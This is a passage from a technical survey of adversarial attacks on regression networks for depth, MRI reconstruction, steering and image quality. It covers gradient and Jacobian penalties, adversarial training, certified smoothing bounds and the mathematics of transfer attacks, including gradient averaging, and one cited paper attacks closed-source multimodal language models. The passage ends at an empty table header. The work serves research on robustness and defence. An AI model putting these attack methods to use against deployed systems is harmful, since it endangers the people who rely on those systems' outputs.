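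Other attacks visibly change physical objects instead of editing pixels directly. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies patches on objects. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that shines patterns of light onto them.

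### Medical image reconstruction

An MRI scanner measures the strength of the wave patterns that make up an image of the body, and a program reconstructs the image from these measurements. To shorten the scan, hospitals can measure only some of the patterns and let the program fill in the rest. Classical programs look for an image that fits the measurements and has a simple structure, such as large areas of even brightness. Neural networks learn from earlier scans what to fill in.

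In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six reconstruction networks. They used gradients to find tiny perturbations that produced severe false patterns in the reconstructed images. When they added small details, such as letters, some networks blurred or lost them. Some networks also produced worse images when given more measurements. Classical methods remained stable on the same perturbed data.

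That comparison favoured the classical methods, because Antun and colleagues had designed the perturbations through white-box attacks on the networks and only transferred them to the classical methods. A fair test has to find the worst perturbation for each method separately.

Two later studies tested both trained networks and classical methods and found no clear advantage for the classical methods. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?*, compared standard networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few changes in brightness. They concluded that the networks were resilient to perturbations designed to disrupt them. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, concluded that trained networks and classical methods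 were both vulnerable. The two studies describe the size of the damage differently, but both contradict the claim that only trained networks are unstable.

### Sensitivity that comes from the problem

Reconstruction can be ill-conditioned, meaning that very different images produce almost the same measurements. Suppose two plausible scans, one with a small lesion and one without, differ by an L2 distance of 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. Any method that reconstructs both correctly, whether a neural network or a classical program, must change its output by 1 when the measurements change by 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

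A method can become less sensitive only by losing some accuracy. It could ignore the difference of 0.01 and output the same image for both patients, but then it would either miss one patient's lesion or show a lesion that the other doesn't have. Classical methods have a setting that controls this trade-off, while a network learns it from the training data.

The reconstruction problem does not explain any sensitivity beyond what accurate reconstruction requires. If the largest singular value of a network's Jacobian were 1,000 near these two scans, the network would be ten times more sensitive than the lesion requires, which is 100. Nobody knows the required sensitivity exactly, because it depends on which images are plausible. Attacking a good classical method with the perturbation that harms it most gives a rough benchmark.

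Depth from a single photo is ambiguous too, since a model room and a real one can look the same in a photo. A depth network therefore has to rely on indirect cues, such as the usual sizes and positions of objects. But changing a photo by three brightness steps doesn't change the room it shows, so the correct depth map stays the same, and the ambiguity doesn't make an error of 6 metres unavoidable.

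## Training networks to be less sensitive

If large input gradients cause the output shifts, a network trained to have smaller gradients should be harder to attack. Training experiments can therefore test this explanation as well as produce defences. In one such test, Liu and colleagues' gradient penalty reduced the score changes on all four image-quality networks.

Researchers also need to measure the error on ordinary inputs, because a network can become less sensitive simply by ignoring its input.

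### The exact result for linear regression

A linear model predicts w·x, so its input gradient is the weight vector w at every input. An attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The attacker picks the direction that makes the existing error larger. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the average squared error under attack as

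(1/N) Σ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)².

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs that an attacker has perturbed. For a linear model, this means minimising the formula above, which acts much like a penalty on the size of the weights. With an L∞ budget, the dual norm is the L1 norm, so the method resembles Lasso, a standard technique that adds the L1 norm of the weights to the training error. When Ribeiro and colleagues varied the strength of each method on data from 442 diabetes patients, the two produced almost the same weights.

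Training with too large an attack budget ε makes the model useless, because setting all the weights to zero then minimises the error under attack. This happens when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X is the matrix of training inputs, y is the vector of labels, and the numerator is measured in the attack's norm. For example, suppose the training data consist of an input of 1 with label 1 and an input of −1 with label −1. The best slope is 1 for any budget below 1. Above 1, the attacker can push either input past zero, and the best model predicts zero for everything.

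Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a small enough budget still fits every label exactly, including the noise that Peng and Yang identified as a source of vulnerability. The resulting function has the smallest dual norm of all the exact fits, so it is as flat as an exact fit allows.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends adversarial training to kernel regression, a classical method for fitting curved functions. The training perturbs the model's internal features instead of its inputs, and the paper reports that the resulting models are also less sensitive to changes in the inputs.

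### Penalising numerical instability

Nguyen and Raff attribute adversarial vulnerability to numerical instability, in which a small change in a calculation's input causes a large change in its result. They designed a penalty that makes a network more stable but still allows output changes that the training data seem to justify.

For each training example xᵢ, the algorithm finds the nearest other training example, whose label is yⱼ. It then draws 100 random perturbations Δ, no larger than a set multiple of the distance between the two examples. Each perturbation adds to the penalty

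- (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + Δ))², if the output changes by more than |yᵢ − yⱼ|;
- 0, if it changes by less.

Suppose two similar houses have prices of $20,000 and $22,000. Near the first house, the predicted price can change by up to $2,000 without a penalty, but a change of $3,000 incurs the full penalty. An ordinary gradient penalty discourages both changes. Nguyen and Raff argue that this causes underfitting, because the ordinary penalty keeps flattening the network even where it is already flatter than the true function.

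The penalty was tested on six prediction tasks. The networks had one hidden layer, and the inputs were tabular, with 13 to 482 columns. A ten-step gradient attack could change each scaled input by up to 0.1. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the tasks.

| Data | No attack: undefended | No attack: stability penalty | Attack: undefended | Attack: stability penalty | Attack: gradient penalty |
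|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| Murders by community | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 287 | 1,910 |
| Position of CT slices | 94 | 145 | 522 | 321 | 376 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.157 |

The clearest evidence comes from the house prices, because the stability penalty barely changed the ordinary error there. Prices are in thousands of dollars, so the typical error under attack fell from about $7,000 to $5,000, compared with $3,800 without an attack. A single gradient-sign step raised the undefended network's error to 48.3, almost as much as ten steps did, which suggests that the network was nearly linear within the budget.

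On the murder data, the penalty mainly produced a better fit. It cut the ordinary error by a factor of seven, but the attack raised the defended network's error by 14%, compared with 9% for the undefended network. On the CT data, the penalty reduced the error under attack by more than a third but raised the ordinary error by half. On the other two tasks, which concerned wear in a ship's engine, the penalty reduced the error under attack by about a third for the compressor but made no clear difference for the turbine.

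In the malware network, which predicts a program's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, the stability penalty helped a little, but the gradient penalty helped much more. Nguyen and Raff used a search to set the strength of the gradient penalty, which came out at 29 times the standard value. The penalty may have had to be this strong because it acts on the gradient of the prediction error, which is close to zero wherever the network already fits a training example well.

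Always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25 on this task. Under attack, neither the undefended network nor the one with the stability penalty did better than that. Nguyen and Raff also trained a network with both penalties and an objective that gives less weight to outliers. The attack raised this network's error only from 0.181 to 0.194, but its error without an attack was nearly three times that of the undefended network.

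These results may not hold for image networks. The stability penalty uses random perturbations, but the worst perturbation can shift a linear output by up to √n times as much as random ones of the same size, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is less than 4 for the 13 inputs in the housing data and 222 for the steering networks' images. An image network could therefore keep its output within the tolerance for every random sample and still exceed that tolerance many times over under attack.

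### Penalising the Jacobian

For a network with several outputs, researchers often penalise the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. The square root of this sum, the Frobenius norm, is never smaller than the largest singular value, so reducing it also limits, to first order, the largest possible output shift.

Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one gradient per output, or 122,880 gradients per photo for the depth network described earlier. Hoffman and colleagues instead pick a random direction in output space and compute a single gradient, that of the output's component along this direction. The squared length of this gradient, multiplied by the number of outputs, equals the squared norm on average. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the penalty increased training time by about 30%, reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and left accuracy at 99%.

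In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) applied a similar penalty in a second phase of training, after ordinary training. They measured the average norm on handwritten digits before and after a DeepFool attack.

| Training | Norm at original digits | Norm at attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
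| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |

Adversarial training didn't reduce the gradient norm at the original digits, but the norm hardly grew under attack. The Jacobian penalty made the norm much smaller at both the original and attacked digits, but it was still about 75% larger at the attacked ones. A penalty that measures the gradient only at training images therefore understates how steep the network becomes along an attack's path.

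*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a different norm of the Jacobian, the L2 length of its longest row. This is the most that any single output can shift per unit of L2 budget. The penalty improved the accuracy and robustness of image classifiers. In a depth network, it would limit the worst error at any one pixel.

### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

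Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the attacked images. Roth and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the network's Jacobian J. The operator norm ‖J‖ is the largest output shift ‖Jδ‖ that a perturbation δ of size 1 can cause, given norms for the input and output.

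With the L2 norm for both, the argument runs as follows:

1. If every image within the budget lies in the same ReLU region as the original, the output shift is exactly Jδ. The largest possible shift is then ε‖J‖.
2. An iterated attack that maximises this shift starts from a random δ. It computes Jδ, multiplies the result by Jᵀ to get a new direction, and takes a step that way.
3. If the step is very large, the new direction swamps the old perturbation. Rescaling to the budget then leaves only the new direction.
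4. The attack is now the same as the repeated multiplication by J and Jᵀ that finds the top singular vector. Training the network to resist this attack therefore penalises ‖J‖, the largest singular value.

Roth and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent because it uses the Jacobian at each training image. Their theorem also covers the L1 and L∞ norms. When the network has one output and the perturbation is bounded in the L∞ norm, the operator norm is ‖∇f(x)‖₁, which Liu and colleagues penalised. Their gradient penalty is therefore equivalent to adversarial training to first order.

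Adversarial training in practice doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because attacks cross many ReLU regions, use moderate steps, and usually maximise the prediction error instead of the output shift. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately if the Jacobian changes little within the perturbation budget.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers support this. Penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value at each training image made a classifier about as robust as adversarial training did. The two classifiers had similar accuracy on ordinary photos, 84.6% and 83.6%, compared with 93.5% after normal training. A third method, which penalised the largest singular value of each layer's weights regardless of the data, lowered accuracy to 80.4% without making the classifier more robust. The product of the layers' largest singular values is only an upper limit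 on the Jacobian's, and reducing it had almost no effect on the Jacobian at real photos.

Roth and colleagues also compared attack perturbations with the Jacobian's singular vectors. In trained classifiers, the perturbations aligned most with the top singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. In an untrained network, the alignment was about the same for all of them. The researchers use this result to explain why training on one-step attacks protects classifiers poorly, since a single step usually approximates the top singular vector poorly.

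That explanation doesn't apply to a regression network with one output, because the top singular vector points along the input gradient and one step finds it. If one-step training fails on such a network, there must be another cause, such as changes in the gradient along the attack's path.

### Training against uncertain attackers

One-step training failed in a regression experiment on wine ratings. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* reports the root-mean-square errors below for attacks with an L2 budget of 2.

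| Training | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 15.32 | 15.19 |
| One-step adversarial | 0.76 | 6.75 | 6.46 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The last two methods treat the attacker's behaviour as uncertain, using a probability distribution over the perturbed inputs that an attacker might produce from each original. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case of this framework in which the attacker always uses the same attack and the network has one fixed set of weights. The mixture method trains the network on inputs perturbed by several attack algorithms with varying settings. In the learned-attacker method, a second network generates the perturbations, and half of each training batch is left unperturbed.

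Fifty steps did no more damage than one, so a stronger attack algorithm doesn't explain why one-step training failed. The algorithm did matter for a handwritten-digit classifier trained on one-step attacks, which was 44% accurate against a one-step attack but only 14% accurate against 50 steps. Adding random noise to the training attacks raised accuracy against 50 steps to 67%, which suggests that variety in the attacks helps. Deng and colleagues' retrained steering networks also resisted one attack better than others, although the attacks had different budgets.

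On the wine data, the undefended network's error of 15 under attack was larger than the whole rating scale of 0 to 10, so the network was plainly wrong, even if the attack changed the inputs enough to describe a somewhat different wine. But most wines in the collection have similar ratings, so always guessing the average would give an error of roughly 0.9. Under attack, the best defended network was probably no more accurate than this guess.

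On a second dataset, about the energy needs of buildings, the 50-step attack raised the error of the undefended networks from 2.32 to 8.55. One-step training reduced the error under attack to 6.26, training with the learned attacker to 3.71, and training with the mixture to 2.93. An attack designed to also make the networks uncertain raised these three errors to 8.59, 5.91 and 4.69.

The framework also includes a defence that leaves training unchanged. It estimates which original inputs are likely to have produced a perturbed one, then averages the predictions for them. On the wine data, the error was about 1.1 both with and without an attack, because the averaging also makes predictions for ordinary inputs less accurate.

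### The cost in accuracy

Robustness doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. In a simulation with one input and 80 noisy training points, Peng and Yang started from a smooth curve and altered it only at the training points, moving it to within a set distance of each label. The original curve, a loose fit to the labels and a tight fit all had an error of 0.072 without an attack. An attack that could move the input by 0.05 raised their errors to 0.158, 0.203 and 0.489, respectively. Fitting the noise less closely thus reduced the error under attack without raising the error on unaltered inputs.

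Other defences reduce accuracy because they assume too strong an attacker. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) trains models to account for people who falsify their data, such as a seller who wants a higher valuation for a house. In tests on wine and property data, giving the simulated adversary too much influence over training made the predictions overly pessimistic. For example, a model that corrects for exaggeration by every seller will undervalue honest sellers' houses.

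The right amount of sensitivity also varies between inputs. If one extra bedroom adds $50,000 to the price of a house in one district and $10,000 in another, a single limit on the gradient will be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. Nguyen and Raff's tolerance adapts to such differences, but it relies on the labels of just two neighbouring examples. If the two labels are equal, the tolerance is zero, and if one is badly wrong, the tolerance is far too large.

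### Certified output bounds

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate sets a limit on the output shift that no perturbation within a stated size can exceed. The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the outputs:

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The averaged network g changes more gradually than f. Averaging requires no retraining, which is one reason *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) tests it on networks that predict where road users will go. Some versions use the median of the outputs instead of the mean, because a few extreme outputs affect the median less. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies median smoothing to image-quality scores.

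Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use the input gradient to obtain a tighter bound. Let C be the variance of f's outputs under the noise. For any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most R, the output of g shifts by at most

R‖∇g(x)‖₂ + √(C − σ²‖∇g(x)‖₂²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the shift that the linear account predicts, and the second allows for everything else. If f is linear, C equals σ²‖∇g(x)‖₂², so the second term is zero and the linear prediction is exact. For small R, the second term grows with R², as the effect of curvature does.

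Zhang and Frank tested a version of this bound on a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. For each of 100 digits, they certified an L2 norm up to which a perturbation would shift the estimate by no more than 10 degrees. This norm averaged 0.210, which changes each pixel by about 2 brightness steps if spread evenly over the 784 pixels. The average was 0.090 without the gradient and 0.120 with an earlier smoothing method.

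For a network that estimates people's ages from photos, the average certified norm was 2.152 for a shift of up to 6 years, which equals about 5 brightness steps per colour value in photos of 64 by 64 pixels. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.75, or three quarters of the brightness range, which must hide much of the face. The certificate guarantees that the estimate is stable, but not that it is correct. Zhang and Frank checked both properties on the 100 digits and found that 95 had an estimate within 10 degrees of the truth and a certificate for perturbations with a norm of 0.15.

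Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit network. The attack succeeded on 82 of the 100 digits, with perturbations that were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified size. For the other 18, it found no successful perturbation within its search limit. But two of the 82 successful perturbations were within the certified size. The method estimates C and the gradient from thousands of noisy copies, and Zhang and Frank attribute the two violations to errors in these estimates. The certificates therefore hold with high probability but are not guaranteed.

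Noise is a particular problem for image-quality networks because they have to detect grain and compression marks. In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) measured how well smoothed scores agreed with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.66 at a noise level of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.25 and about zero at 0.5.

Shumitskaya and colleagues instead added the noise to 512 internal features that the network computes from the photo. The rank correlation stayed at 0.91 for all three noise levels. Part of this advantage may come from retraining the last layers on photos from the same collection, since the simplest smoothing methods involved no retraining. In a test on 100 photos, a ten-step attack raised an undefended network's scores by up to 60%, but the defended network's scores fell, as they should when a photo gets noisier.

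However, the certificate is weaker than it appears because it relies on the linear approximation without accounting for the approximation's error. The method converts a limit on the features into a limit on the photo by dividing the feature noise level by the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the original photo. If the network becomes steeper nearby, as the stereo network did under an iterated attack, a perturbation within the stated limit can change the features by more than the certificate allows.

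## Why a perturbation made on one network can move another

Let f be the source network in a transfer attack and h the target network. The attacker takes the source's gradient-sign step, δ = ε·sign(∇f(x)). To first order, this shifts the target's output by ∇h(x)·δ, which gives

h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ ε∇h(x)·sign(∇f(x)).

Colour values where the two gradients have the same sign add to the shift, and those where the signs differ subtract from it. If p is the share of ‖∇h(x)‖₁ that comes from entries with matching signs, the shift becomes

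ε‖∇h(x)‖₁(2p − 1).

The part before the bracket is the shift that a white-box attack on the target would cause. The bracket measures how well the two gradients align. It is 1 if every sign matches, 0 if entries with matching and opposite signs carry equal weight, and negative if those with opposite signs carry more, in which case the output moves the other way. The size of the source's gradient has no effect because the sign step discards it.

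Under an L2 budget, the perturbation points along ∇f(x) itself, and the shift is ε₂‖∇h(x)‖₂cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the entries of the two gradients are jointly normal, 2p − 1 is about equal to cos θ.

### A worked example

In the steering example, a white-box attack that changes each of 49,152 colour values by at most 2/255 shifts the output by 0.3. The table shows the effect of a transferred perturbation on the same target. The noise comparison assumes that all gradient entries are of equal size.

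| Sign agreement, weighted by the target's gradient | Shift | Multiple of the typical random-noise shift | Budget needed for a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.006 | 4 | 100/255 |
| 55% | 0.03 | 22 | 20/255 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 44 | 10/255 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 111 | 4/255 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 222 | 2/255 |

At 55% agreement, the perturbation moves the target's output about 22 times as far as random noise does, so the source's gradient carries information about the target's. A study with a success threshold of 0.3 would still count this as a failure, and would report a transfer rate of zero if every image behaved this way.

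Tests on classifiers often leave more room for imperfect alignment. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far they had to move handwritten digits before a network changed its answer. The average distance along the attack's direction was 1.64 in the L2 norm, but their attacks used a norm of 5. A second network with a similar margin could therefore respond only a third as strongly and still change its answer. A steering attack that barely reaches the threshold on the network it was made on can miss it on a second network that responds slightly less strongly.

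### From A to B and from B to A

Swapping the source and target networks can change how far the target's output moves. Under an L2 budget, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is the same both ways, so the difference comes only from the length of the target's gradient. If network A's gradient has length 1 and network B's has length 5, a perturbation made on A shifts B five times as far as one made on B shifts A.

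Under an L∞ budget, the alignment can also depend on which network the perturbation was made on, because the target's gradient determines how much each sign counts. Suppose an image has three values, A's gradient is (10, −1, −1) and B's is (1, 1, 1). B's sign step raises every value and shifts A's output by 8ε, two-thirds of the largest possible shift. A's sign step raises the first value and lowers the other two, which lowers B's output by ε when the attacker wants to raise it.

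Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, tested how gradient length affects transfer between digit classifiers. They trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights but pushed their gradients towards different lengths. When the lengths were 0.1 and 7, perturbations transferred to the network with the longer gradient 77% of the time and to the one with the shorter gradient 14% of the time.

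The direction of this difference fits the formula, but its size does not. With lengths of 0.1 and 0.5, the formula predicts a fivefold difference in shift, yet the transfer rate was 82% both ways. The budget was 1, which is the whole brightness range if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so even the less sensitive network's output may have shifted enough to change its answer.

### When the errors have opposite signs

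In regression, if the attacker maximises the prediction error instead of moving the output in a chosen direction, a perturbation that increases the source network's error can reduce the target network's error. Suppose the correct steering angle is 0.10, the source outputs 0.15 and the target outputs 0.05. The attack raises the source's output, away from the correct value. If it also raises the target's output by 0.03, the target's error falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

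When one network predicts too high and the other too low, a perturbation that increases the first network's error can transfer and reduce the second's. The gradients of the two errors point in opposite directions, even if the gradients of the two outputs match perfectly. Researchers who measure the growth in error would conclude that the perturbation helped the target and miss that it transferred. They can avoid this problem by choosing which way to shift the output and measuring the output itself.

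### Why gradients might align

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear model. A learning method that generalises should find similar weights from different samples of the data, and similar weights give similar gradients. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the transfer of perturbations between linear classifiers is directly related to how similar the classifiers are.

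For other networks, similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. Suppose the source equals the target plus a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.1 of L2 distance. The two outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the ripple's slope reaches 0.63. The target's gradient in the steering example has a length of about 0.17, so the ripple could largely determine the direction of the source's gradient.

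If networks rely on faint patterns that predict the target, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same patterns. Their gradients would then share a component along those patterns.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a perturbation computed from the data alone. They took the difference between the average handwritten 3 and the average 7, and used it to move each digit an L2 distance of 4 towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. All three models evidently responded to a direction that the data determined.

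This perturbation changed each pixel by about 36 brightness steps on average and left a faint trace of the other digit in some images, so some of the shared features were visible. A regression version could use the covariance between each pixel value and the correct output, which gives a direction that doesn't depend on any particular network.

**Jointly harmful directions.** Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that linear classifiers fitted to the same data share a direction that harms all of them. A linear classifier labels a point x by the sign of w·x + b. Let w* be the weights of the classifier that separates the training points with the widest margin. A standard result says that w* = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1, no αᵢ is negative, and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier that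 labels every training point correctly,

w·w* = Σαᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0,

because each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive. Moving along w* therefore raises the score of every such classifier, and moving against it lowers every score. Charles and colleagues extend the result to classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. With high probability, one direction harms both on a large share of the training points, provided that each classifier labels most of its own points correctly and confidently.

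The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack on one classifier will find the shared direction. Charles and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of two accurate classifiers in which moving an input along the steepest direction of either one doesn't change the label the other assigns.

In the simpler case of linear regression, two models that fit every training example exactly both satisfy w·(x₁ − x₂) = y₁ − y₂ for any two training images, where w is the model's weight vector. Adding a fraction t of the difference between those images to any input therefore shifts both outputs by t(y₁ − y₂). The models' weights can differ only in directions perpendicular to all such differences. When there are fewer training images than pixel values, many of these perpendicular directions exist, and the training labels don't determine the weights there. An attacker who follows one model's whole gradient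 puts part of the perturbation into these directions, where the other model may respond differently.

### Accurate models that do not share perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether perturbations must transfer between any two accurate but vulnerable models, and constructed a counterexample from the 3s and 7s. On the original digits, a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, both exceeded 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them.

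The researchers then altered two pixels near the centre of every image, allowing negative pixel values. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s, so their product identified the digit perfectly, but neither pixel was informative alone. The linear model therefore ignored them and relied on the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model relied on the product.

Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, and changes to the two special pixels fooled only the quadratic model. The attacker could still fool both models by combining the two perturbations.

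The example is artificial, but it disproves the general claim. It also suggests that transfer may be weak in regression because two accurate networks may rely on different evidence. Liu and colleagues note in *SEGA* that Jari Korhonen and others gave this explanation for poor transfer between image-quality networks.

### Tests of gradient alignment on classifiers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the first-order transfer formula and tested it on classifiers. Their attack raises or lowers a two-class classifier's continuous score, depending on the correct label, so the derivation applies unchanged to regression. But they measured success by the share of wrong labels.

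The researchers trained source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s, using several learning methods. For each pair, they measured the cosine between the two models' gradients and the ratio of the target's error rate under the transferred attack to its error rate under a white-box attack. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had significantly higher ratios, as the formula predicts. Tests on Android malware detection supported the same conclusions.

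Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler, more strongly regularised source models usually produced perturbations that transferred better. This held even when they trained the sources on a fifth of the data. They explain that a complex model's loss varies more from one training set to another, so an attack may settle on a local peak that exists only in the source.

These comparisons are correlations, and pairs with aligned gradients may be alike in other ways that help transfer. Adam and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they trained pairs of digit classifiers to have a chosen angle between their gradients and kept the gradient lengths similar. Ordinary pairs had an average cosine of 0.21. The table gives the transfer rates in both directions.

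| Angle sought in training | Iterated sign attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% and 31% | 4% and 5% |
| Parallel | 72% and 74% | 70% and 69% |
| Perpendicular | 12% and 13% | 2% and 2% |
| Opposite | 44% and 49% | 46% and 49% |

Parallel gradients more than doubled transfer, and perpendicular gradients roughly halved it. Transfer still occurred with opposite gradients, even though the perturbation should then make the target more confident in the correct label. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients weren't exactly opposite, or that the attack went past a peak in the target's confidence to where confidence fell again. The second explanation is more likely, especially with a budget of 1, because confidence should still rise at the average cosine of −0.91.

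In regression, opposite gradients would offer no protection, because the perturbation would move the target's output about as far as it would with parallel gradients, only in the other direction. Perpendicular gradients would prevent the transferred shift to first order, but an attacker who can compute both gradients could still shift both outputs. If these gradients have equal length, an L2 step along their average shifts each output by about 71% of its white-box shift.

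### Smoothness and later findings

The transfer formula is a first-order estimate, so it ignores curvature. If the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of L2 distance, a perturbation δ that is perpendicular to the gradient at the original input can still shift the output by up to ½β‖δ‖₂². *TRS* (2021) proves related limits on transfer between classifiers and concludes that perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if the networks are also smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly.

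The same study trained groups of digit classifiers to have perpendicular gradients. With this alone, accuracy fell to 0% under a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.1. Penalising gradient size at the training images raised accuracy to 73%, and penalising it at the steepest nearby point raised accuracy to 93%. These were white-box attacks on the whole group, and smaller gradients make each network harder to attack directly, so the figures don't isolate the effect on transfer.

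Smoothness in the source network has a more complicated effect on transfer than Demontis and colleagues suggested. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained source classifiers against attacks of different sizes. Perturbations transferred better from classifiers trained against small attacks than from ordinary classifiers, but worse from those trained against large attacks. Larger training attacks made the sources smoother but also made their gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets.

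*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers by robustness and found no consistent relationship between robustness and how well their perturbations transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. This could happen if transfer first improves and then worsens as robustness increases. Recent work still uses the same two factors. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies language models that accept images, analyses transfer by assuming a limit on how quickly the target's gradient changes.

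### Averaging gradients

An attacker may be able to remove parts of the source's gradient that the target doesn't share. Liu and colleagues average the source's gradient over noisy copies of the image, then average the results over several source networks:

ĝ = (1/Km) ΣₖΣᵢ ∇fₖ(x + σuᵢₖ).

Here K is the number of networks, m is the number of noisy copies for each network, and each uᵢₖ is Gaussian noise. The attack then takes a sign step along ĝ. Averaging over copies removes a different kind of mismatch than averaging over networks.

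Averaging the source network's gradient over many noisy copies of the input gives the gradient of the network that randomised smoothing produces. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a ripple in the output that repeats every 2σ shrinks to less than 1% of its height, while a trend that repeats every 20σ keeps about 95%. This helps perturbations transfer if networks for the same task share broad trends but have different small ripples. Too much noise also removes shared detail, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, transfer improved and then worsened as σ grew. If the source network is linear, its gradient is the same at every copy, so smoothing does not change it.

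Smoothing does not remove a difference between networks that stays the same around the image, but averaging over networks can reduce it. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared component and an individual one, and that the individual components are perpendicular to the shared one and to each other. Averaging over K networks leaves the length of the shared component unchanged and shrinks the individual part by a factor of √K.

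If the shared component makes up 10% of each gradient's squared length, the cosine between any two gradients is 0.1. The table applies this to the steering example, with normally distributed entries.

| Source networks averaged | Cosine with the target's gradient | Shift of the target's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 | 0.09 |

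Even an unlimited number of source networks can't bring the shift near 0.3, because the target has an individual component that none of them contains. Real networks may also share mistakes with only some other networks, and adding similar sources would then help less.

The attacker should average the gradients before taking their signs. Averaging finished sign perturbations leaves part of the budget unused, because a colour value moves by the full ε only if all the sources agree on its direction. With three sources whose signs are independent, the average size of the change is half of ε.

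Liu and colleagues tested smoothing and averaging over three networks, separately and together, on one image-quality network. The average score change was 7.0 points with neither step, 7.8 with averaging alone, 9.1 with smoothing alone and 10.4 with both. Smoothing helped more, which suggests that much of the mismatch came from small ripples rather than stable differences between the networks.

They also prove that the distance between ĝ and the target's gradient is at most about (Lσ + C/σ)√n, where L is the fastest rate at which the target's gradient changes and C is the largest difference between any source's output and the target's. This bound reflects the trade-off between too little noise and too much, but it doesn't shrink as the attacker adds networks, so it can't explain why averaging over them helps.

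The limit is also very loose for images. With 49,152 colour values, a noise level of 10/255 and outputs that never differ by more than 0.01, the C/σ term alone allows an error of about 57. That is more than 300 times the length of the target's gradient in the steering example, so the theorem would not restrict the direction of ĝ.

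## Transfer tests across architectures, capacities and training methods

Deng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use perturbations made on one steering network against another. They made perturbations on each of their three networks, added them to road images, and fed the images to the other two. All three networks were trained on the same Udacity frames. The table gives the share of images on which the target's output moved by more than 0.3.

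| Source | Target | Optimisation, one perturbation for all images | Generator, one perturbation per image | Generator, one perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
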